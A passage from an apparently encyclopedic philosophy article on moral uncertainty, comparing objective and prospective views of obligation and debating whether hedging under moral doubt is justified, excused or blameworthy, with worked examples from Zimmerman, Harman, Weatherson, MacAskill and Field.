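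Her answer is correct, so her evidence supports drug A. But Littlejohn thinks that someone who is bad at maths should still give drug B. Drug A has a higher expected value than drug B only if the chance that it cures is above 6/7. Since the professor might tell the truth even after a wrong answer, the doctor would have to be more than about 71 per cent sure of her calculation. Littlejohn worries that if obligation depends on that confidence, overconfident doctors ought to take risks that they plainly shouldn't.

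Zimmerman revised the Prospective View in response to Smith. In *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), he holds that what a person ought to do depends on the evidence she has actually availed herself of, not on all the evidence available to her. The colleague's remark is about probabilities that Harry doesn't have, so it no longer implies that doing nothing is wrong.

The revision has a drawback. Suppose Harry already has notes from which he could calculate the expectable values, and that they come to −24 for no treatment and 7 for treatment F, the figures Smith uses to make the colleague's remark plausible. On the revised view, Harry ought to give no treatment if he hasn't yet done the calculation, but once he has done it, giving no treatment would be wrong. Most people would say he learned something from the calculation about what he ought to have done all along. Bykvist argues that the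 revised view's implications are very troubling and conflict with every traditional moral theory and with Zimmerman's own earlier position.

### How far apart the two views are

Peter Graham defended the Objective View against Zimmerman in 2010. As Holly Smith describes his position in *The Zimmerman-Graham Debate on Objectivism versus Prospectivism* (2018), a conscientious person has to balance fulfilling her obligations against avoiding the worst wrongs, so she can choose an act she believes is objectively wrong. *Moral Conscientiousness and the Subjectivism/Objectivism Debate about Moral Wrongness* defends the same picture, on which a conscientious person's concern to avoid an act depends on how wrong it is.

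Zimmerman responds that Graham's position differs from his own only in terminology. Smith turns this into a dilemma for Graham: either his theory recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, and those recommendations are implausible, or it recommends the same acts and isn't a serious challenge to Zimmerman.

If an act's wrongness is the amount by which its value falls short of the best option's, minimising expected wrongness always leads to the same choice as maximising expected value. In Jill's case, the best drug is worth 50 whichever drug it is. Drug B falls short by 10, while drugs A and C each fall short by either 0 or 150, which is 75 on average, so a person who minimises expected wrongness gives drug B. The choices match because an option's expected shortfall is the average value of the best option minus the option's own expected value, and the average value of the best option is the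 same whatever she chooses.

The recommendations differ if a conscientious person gives extra weight to the worst wrongs. Suppose she minimises the average square of the wrongness. She would choose a certain wrong of 60 units over an even chance of 0 or 100, because the square of 60 is 3,600 and the gamble's average square is 5,000. She would do so even though the gamble's average wrongness is 50. Under Smith's dilemma, this choice would be an objection to Graham. But people who think it reckless to gamble in Field's version of the case, where all the expected values are equal, may find the choice acceptable.

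Graham can also accept that the recommendations coincide. He is defending the Objective View against the charge that it can't account for Jill's conscientious choice. He answers that charge if he can explain why she gives drug B without himself calling her choice right, whether or not Zimmerman would advise her differently. Graham (2021) still tentatively defends the Objective View in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*.

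Bykvist argues that Zimmerman fails to draw a clear and coherent distinction between the Prospective View and the Objective View. Kiesewetter identifies a related problem. Zimmerman says that on the Objective View one ought to do what is actually best in terms of what matters morally, and he wants this formula to fit every moral theory. But some Kantians don't think that acts are right because they promote or realise something valuable. To include them, Zimmerman has to use "what matters morally" to mean whatever makes acts obligatory, which makes the formula trivial. A supporter of the Prospective View could then accept it too, by saying that what matters morally is expectable value.

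Kiesewetter would state the disagreement in terms of reasons instead. He prefers the view that a person's obligations depend only on the reasons available to her, such as those given by facts she knows. He thinks this formulation is neutral between moral theories and also applies to questions about what to believe, where talk of maximising value fits poorly.

Bykvist agrees with Zimmerman that obligation depends on the agent's epistemic position, but thinks Zimmerman has chosen the wrong body of evidence. This causes a problem when someone better informed gives advice. If a colleague who knows that drug A would cure John tells Jill that she ought to give it, the colleague seems to be right and to disagree with Jill's earlier judgement that she ought to give drug B. But if obligation depends on Jill's present evidence, her earlier judgement was true, and the colleague's advice becomes true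 only because Jill hears it. The Objective View, on which Jill ought to have given drug A from the start, explains the advice more simply. It has more difficulty explaining Jill's own judgement before she hears the advice.

Littlejohn suggests that this judgement might be about a conditional obligation. The doctor ought to give drug B if she doesn't know which drug is best and a wrong guess could be disastrous. He compares this to advising a student who would do best to study law but never will. A good adviser recommends a strong graduate programme in philosophy, which she considers second best. Zimmerman rejects this use of conditional obligation, and Littlejohn admits that supporters of the Objective View would have to explain such obligations in a way that suits their theory.

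Zimmerman continued to defend his view in *In Defense of Prospectivism about Moral Obligation* (2018), a reply to his critics published in the same issue of the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* as the papers by Bykvist, Smith and Kiesewetter.

### When someone is almost sure that her act is wrong

Smith's other objection in 2011 was that Zimmerman's constraint treats belief very differently from near-certainty. Suppose the Objective View has a probability of 0.9998 on Jill's evidence. She should still give drug B, even though there is a 0.9998 chance that this is wrong, and Zimmerman allows that a conscientious person may run such a risk. The same is true at 0.99998. Yet if Jill simply believes that giving drug B is wrong, the constraint implies that she can't give it conscientiously. Smith sees no reason why the small difference between near-certainty and belief should matter so much.

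The amended constraint has a similar problem, for example when someone with 95 per cent credence in one moral theory and 5 per cent in another chooses between two options.

| | First theory (95%) | Second theory (5%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | −1,000 | −40.5 |
| Option B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option A's expected score is 9.5 − 50 = −40.5, so option B maximises expected choiceworthiness. But she is 95 per cent sure that option B is wrong and option A is right. If that is enough for belief, choosing option B means doing what she believes to be wrong when she could do something she believes to be right, which violates even the amended constraint. Requiring more confidence for belief doesn't solve the problem. With these scores, option B has the higher expected score until her credence in the first theory exceeds about 99.01 per cent, and a larger possible loss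 would raise that threshold closer to 100.

If belief requires certainty, the conflict disappears. Someone certain that option A is right and option B is wrong has credence only in theories on which A is more choiceworthy, so A must also have the higher expected choiceworthiness.

MacAskill and colleagues call the amended constraint uncontroversial, but they reject a very similar principle that Johan Gustafsson proposed in unpublished work. Under his principle, a conscientious person who is almost certain that one option is wrong and another is right would not choose the first. Gustafsson thought that their argument about Tracy, who is 98 per cent confident in some version of prioritarianism, depended on this principle. He argued that following it leads to dominated sequences of choices, which are worse than some available alternative.

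This could happen with 100 options arranged in a circle. Suppose someone divides her credence equally among 100 theories and can swap each option for the next. Each swap is a change for the better according to 99 of the theories and for the worse according to the remaining one, which is different for each swap. If she always does what she is 99 per cent sure is right, she will go all the way round and end up where she started. If each swap also involves a small loss, too small to change which theories count the swap as better, she will be worse off according to all 100 theories than if she had stayed put.

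MacAskill and colleagues reply that their argument doesn't rely on Gustafsson's principle, which is inconsistent with maximising expected choiceworthiness. They can consistently keep the amended constraint only if believing that an act is wrong requires more than being almost certain that it is wrong.

That makes their explanation of the original constraint's appeal less convincing. They say that people who believe one act is wrong typically believe another is right, but if belief requires certainty, few people facing a hard moral question believe either. It also makes Zimmerman's constraint easier to satisfy. If Susan had even a little credence in an intermediate weight for chimpanzee welfare, she could split the drug without violating the constraint.

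Belief might instead mean treating a question as settled. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million is almost certain that it will lose, but she doesn't throw it away before the draw. Similarly, a person who chooses option B because of the 5 per cent risk isn't treating it as settled that B is wrong, so she doesn't violate the amended constraint. But then she can't use the constraint to decide whether a 5 per cent doubt is large enough to take into account, which is what she needs to know.

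## Blame for hedging and for false moral certainty

Even if a conscientious person can knowingly do a slight wrong, she might still deserve blame for it. If knowing wrongdoing always deserves blame, Susan deserves blame for splitting the drug, even though that is the sensible thing to do.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that people sometimes have a valid excuse for doing wrong knowingly, as Susan does. She tried hard to find out which act was right and couldn't, so she accepted a minor wrong to avoid risking a major one. They think she would have deserved blame if she had cared only about avoiding wrongdoing and ignored how serious the possible wrongs were. Someone with that attitude would gamble on one of the undivided options, since only those have any chance of being right.

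*Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (Harman 2011) discusses Gideon Rosen's view that blame always traces back to "clear-eyed akrasia", which means doing wrong while aware that one has most reason to do something else. Susan knows that some other option is better, but she thinks that, given her doubts, she should split the drug, so she doesn't act against her own judgement about what to do. She therefore lacks the weakness of will that makes akrasia seem blameworthy.

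### Excuse or justification

People who are excused by ignorance usually don't know that their act is wrong. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, describes a woman who gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to believe is a cure. She isn't to blame, because she doesn't know that she is poisoning him. Susan, by contrast, knows that splitting the drug is wrong, but not which alternative is right. MacAskill and colleagues stipulate that chimpanzee welfare in fact counts equally, so she should have given Charlotte the whole drug. She was free to do so, but she couldn't have known that it was right.

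Even Harman, who generally denies that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing, allows a possible exception. She thinks a person who does wrong while unsure whether her act is wrong may well be blameworthy, but perhaps not if she has no option she is sure is permissible.

But calling this an excuse seems too weak. An excuse concedes that an act was wrong but denies that the person is to blame, whereas a justification gives a good enough reason for doing it. An exhausted parent who snaps at a child may have an excuse, but nobody would have advised her to snap. Susan's friends, by contrast, could advise her in advance to split the drug. MacAskill and colleagues also call her act morally commendable and say she deserves praise for not risking a serious wrong, but an excuse would only spare her blame.

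Harman treats Jackson's drug case as one of justification. In her version, the doctor knows that giving the safe medicine is objectively wrong, but it is what he should do given everything he knows and believes. She thinks this is why he is blameless.

MacAskill and colleagues could say the same about Susan, since they think that in one sense she ought to split the drug. On this view, her choice is justified given her doubts, and she needs an excuse only for falling short of the true moral theory. Someone who denies that moral doubts can affect what a person ought to do can't justify her choice this way, and must either excuse her or blame her.

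How Susan should feel afterwards also matters. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) compares Hannah, whose spouse falls ill after she chooses an apparently safe restaurant, with Hannibal, a sexist father in the 1950s who saves for his son's education but not his daughter's. When they discover their mistakes, Hannah need not reproach herself, but Hannibal should feel guilt and shame. Weatherson concludes that moral ignorance is at best an excuse.

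Suppose Susan later learns that Charlotte's welfare counted equally. She would wish she had given Charlotte the whole drug, but she could still advise anyone with the same doubts to split it. In this respect she resembles Hannah. If she should feel guilty about anything, it is her earlier doubt that Charlotte mattered.

### Max, who is certain that he should kill

Elizabeth Harman thinks that people can deserve blame for their moral beliefs. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) includes the case of Max, who works for a Mafia "family". He is certain that loyalty obliges him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests require it, and he would be ashamed to refuse. In her 2019 version of the case, a Mafia member kills a shop owner who won't pay a weekly extortion fee. The killer has no false beliefs about the facts and knows that his victim is innocent.

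Suppose that what people should do depends on their credences in moral theories. Then someone who is certain of a theory should do whatever it requires, so Max should kill. Harman thinks people are blameworthy only if they act as they shouldn't, given their whole state of mind, so Max would be blameless. But she considers him clearly blameworthy, and concludes that moral uncertainty doesn't change what people should do.

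On her alternative, which she calls Actualism, what a person should do usually depends on the true morality and the person's beliefs about the facts. A person's moral beliefs matter only as evidence about the facts. For example, if a trusted friend says that pressing a button would be deeply wrong, that may well be because pressing it would hurt someone. Susan already knows the relevant facts, so Actualism implies that she should give Charlotte the whole drug.

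Harman also describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure he should keep the promise, but has 10 per cent credence in a conservative view on which teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If breaking the promise counts as 10 units of wrongness, refusing to teach her has an expected wrongness of 9. Someone who minimised expected wrongness would refuse if teaching her counted as more than 90 units on the conservative view. Harman thinks the daughter could reasonably resent the refusal, even if she knew her father was only being cautious.

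This example is harder for defenders of hedging than Max's, because the father isn't certain of anything false. He weighs his credences just as Susan does. Defenders could reply that he shouldn't have given the conservative view as much as 10 per cent credence. With 0.1 per cent, he would refuse only if teaching her were more than 9,990 units wrong on that view. But MacAskill and colleagues don't take a position on whether a decision should depend on the credences people have or the ones they ought to have.

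### Whether trying hard is enough

MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone doesn't excuse anyone, and that Hitler would be to blame for the Holocaust even if he was certain it was right. They think Susan is different because she considered all the relevant facts and all the available information about the relevant moral views. If she had formed her credences on blind faith, they wouldn't call her praiseworthy.

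They can therefore reject Harman's inference that people who do what they should, given their credences, are blameless. Someone could respond sensibly to her moral credences and still deserve blame because she formed them carelessly. Harman objects that this understates Max's guilt. On this view, he would be to blame for thinking badly and thereby causing deaths, but not for the killings themselves, even though he knew his victims were innocent.

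Harman imagines a version of Max who has thought an ordinary amount about morality and taken opposing arguments seriously. He believes other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality that neglects what they owe to their own. She thinks he is still blameworthy, even if other people's testimony justified his beliefs.

One could answer that Susan's best effort involves much more than an ordinary amount of thought. It is hard to imagine someone considering all the available moral evidence and remaining certain that extortionists may kill shopkeepers. But if the excuse requires this much effort, few real people can use it. For example, a doctor with two dying patients will rarely have thoroughly studied the moral status of animals.

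Harman's deeper objection is that a false moral belief is itself a failure to care. Believing that an act is wrong because it would kill an innocent person is a way of caring about innocent people's lives. Max's belief that he may kill the shopkeeper therefore shows that he cares too little about the shopkeeper's life. On this account, people are blameworthy for wrong acts that result from caring too little about what in fact matters, however hard they tried to be moral.

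MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who has done her best to identify what makes acts wrong has done all we can expect of her. It would have been better if she had succeeded, but they don't think her failure makes her less praiseworthy. They assume that blame depends on effort, which Harman denies. Susan's effort shows that she cares about acting morally, but not that she cares enough about chimpanzees.

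Even so, Harman's account gives little reason to blame Susan. Blame on that account depends on both how wrong the act is and how little the person cares, and splitting the drug is only 2 points worse than giving it all to Charlotte. Susan also shows considerable concern for Charlotte by giving her half the drug even though she thinks Charlotte's welfare may not matter at all. One can therefore reject the excuse for Max without blaming Susan much.

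Harman also denies that knowing one's act is wrong always makes it more blameworthy. She compares two men who campaign against same-sex marriage. Kurt sincerely believes such marriages are wrong, while Louis believes same-sex couples have a right to marry but campaigns for money. Mark, who can't marry his partner because of their campaign, can resent both men for denying him this right. He can also resent Kurt for thinking his relationship is worth less than a heterosexual one. Harman concludes that Kurt is more blameworthy, although only Louis knows he is doing wrong. If she is right, Susan's knowledge that splitting the drug is wrong isn't enough to make her blameworthy.

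### Whether moral recklessness is wrong

The case for praising Susan depends on the claim that giving the whole drug to one patient would be reckless. Weatherson denies that moral recklessness is wrong. In one example, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. It probably contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic. She shouldn't use it, even if it turns out to be sweetener. In another example, Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She has studied the arguments and concluded that eating meat is permissible. In the example she is right, but she isn't certain. Weatherson thinks she does nothing wrong by ordering the steak. Carla might poison people, whereas Martha knows what will happen to a cow and is unsure only how much that matters morally.

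Weatherson also argues against the simple rule that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another is definitely permissible. This rule would condemn Martha. If she accepted it, her doubt about steak would let her infer that eating it was wrong, so she couldn't coherently remain unsure. But it is coherent to be unsure about eating meat. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by calling the risky option inappropriate instead of wrong, so Martha can be certain that ordering steak is inappropriate while doubting that it is wrong. Weatherson recognises that his argument doesn't apply to a rule that uses two terms, but he suspects that such a rule's appeal comes from the simpler one.

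Weatherson's main argument is an analogy with self-interest. Bob is almost sure, correctly, that appreciating beauty doesn't in itself make a person's life better. He could stop at an art gallery on his way home, but he wouldn't enjoy the art. Weatherson thinks Bob is perfectly rational to skip it, despite a small chance that he is mistaken about what makes a life go well. MacAskill and colleagues answer that a visit would take time Bob could spend on something he enjoys more. If he had two equally long and tiring routes home, and only one passed great architecture, they think he should take that one.

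They also describe Rebecca, who gives equal credence to the view that a good life consists of pleasure and the view that it consists of self-realisation. She can have a life devoted entirely to one of these, or a mixed life with very nearly as much of each. The mixed life seems clearly sensible, although it is best on neither view. Rebecca's position is much closer to Susan's than Bob's or Martha's is, because Bob and Martha can act on views they are almost sure are true, while Rebecca and Susan have no such view.

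### Caring about rightness as well as welfare

Weatherson also bases his charge of fetishism on Martha's case. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner and, in the example, she has no obligation to. To refuse the steak because eating it might be wrong, she would have to care about morality as such.

MacAskill and colleagues test the charge with a choice between two options whose effects are unknown.

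| | First theory (50%) | Second theory (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Right | Major wrong |
| Option B | Minor wrong | Right |

A conscientious person should choose option B, because she cares more about avoiding a major wrong than a minor one. She can't base this choice on anyone's welfare, since she doesn't know whom she would affect or how. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to ask what someone should do given only her moral doubts.

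Weatherson has a good answer to this version. He discusses a similar case, in which an ethics committee is divided over a medical school's research plan. He says that the dean is taking a risk about the facts if he doesn't know what makes the plan seem wrong. Likewise, the label "major wrong" is a warning that option A might seriously harm someone.

The second version of the table is therefore more important. In it, the person knows which features of each option make it right or wrong on each theory, and is unsure only which theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues think a good person cares about both these features and rightness, and they argue that the two concerns match in a conscientious person. If option A would be a major wrong because it causes suffering, she will want to avoid the suffering as well as the wrong. She has both concerns as reasons to choose option B, so she doesn't have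 to be a fetishist to choose it.

Suppose a minor wrong counts as 10 units and a major wrong as 100. The expected wrongness is then 50 for option A and 5 for option B. If her credence in the first theory rose to 80 per cent, the figures would be 20 and 8. Option B would have the lower expected wrongness until her credence passed about 91 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues discuss the 80 per cent case but do not settle at this stage how to weigh credence against severity.

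Weatherson doubts that concerns have to follow credences in this way. In his example, Annie learns something that makes it slightly more likely that her brother did something horrible. She wouldn't value their relationship if he had, but she can reasonably go on valuing it as much as before. This may show that Martha's small doubt about meat needn't change how much she cares about cows. The example is less persuasive for Susan, because someone with 50 per cent credence that Charlotte's welfare matters as much as a human's would seem callous if she didn't care about it at all.

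Weatherson adds that if rightness is only one of a person's concerns, other concerns can outweigh it. Martha's enjoyment of steak might outweigh it, but Susan has no comparable interest in gambling. He also defends the stronger view that rightness as such shouldn't motivate people at all, though he admits this seems implausible at first. But he allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly or free-riding. MacAskill and colleagues consider this a large concession, since someone can be unsure whether kindness matters more than honesty and still need to decide what to do.

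### Whether factual and moral Jackson cases differ

Field argues in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* that moral recklessness is as bad as factual recklessness, and that apparent differences between them come from the details of the examples. In her moral Jackson case, a doctor called Tanishka has a patient who wants her to amputate a healthy leg. She doesn't know whether respecting his autonomy matters more than avoiding harm. Amputating could be very good or very bad, and so could refusing and keeping him under surveillance to stop him from doing it himself. Field thinks Tanishka should choose psychiatric treatment, which would probably relieve some of his symptoms without curing him.

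Field offers two explanations of why it seems acceptable for Martha to eat steak. People may be allowed to take small moral risks for pleasure, as they do when they drive to an art gallery despite the chance of killing someone. Alternatively, Martha may be doing something impermissible but too minor to deserve blame. The stakes are low, she is confident, and she has studied the question. Field thinks Martha would seem less innocent if she were choosing a lifetime of eating meat, or if she had never looked at the arguments.

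The numbers in Field's illustration strengthen her point. Steak gives Martha 20 units of pleasure and tofu gives her 5, while eating steak has a moral value of −10 if it is wrong. If pleasure and moral value could be added, steak would total 10 and tofu 5, even if Martha were certain that eating steak was wrong. The intuition that she may eat it could therefore come from how minor the wrong would be rather than from her uncertainty.

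Huckleberry Finn raises a different difficulty. He helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that doing so is wrong, yet he seems to deserve praise. Field replies that we praise him for responding to Jim's humanity, not for ignoring his own moral beliefs. If Huck had freed Jim only to spite Jim's owner, he would deserve no praise, even though he would have taken the same moral risk.

If moral caution were always a virtue, reformers such as Rosa Parks would seem reckless for acting against their communities' moral views. Field replies that widespread disagreement needn't undermine a well-supported belief, especially when those who disagree are biased or have worse evidence. She contrasts Parks with Martin, who picks up racist views from online forums and shouts obscenities at his Turkish neighbours. For Field, the difference is that only Parks had good evidence for her beliefs. On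 Harman's account, Martin would be blameworthy even if his evidence were good, because he knows how he is treating his neighbours.
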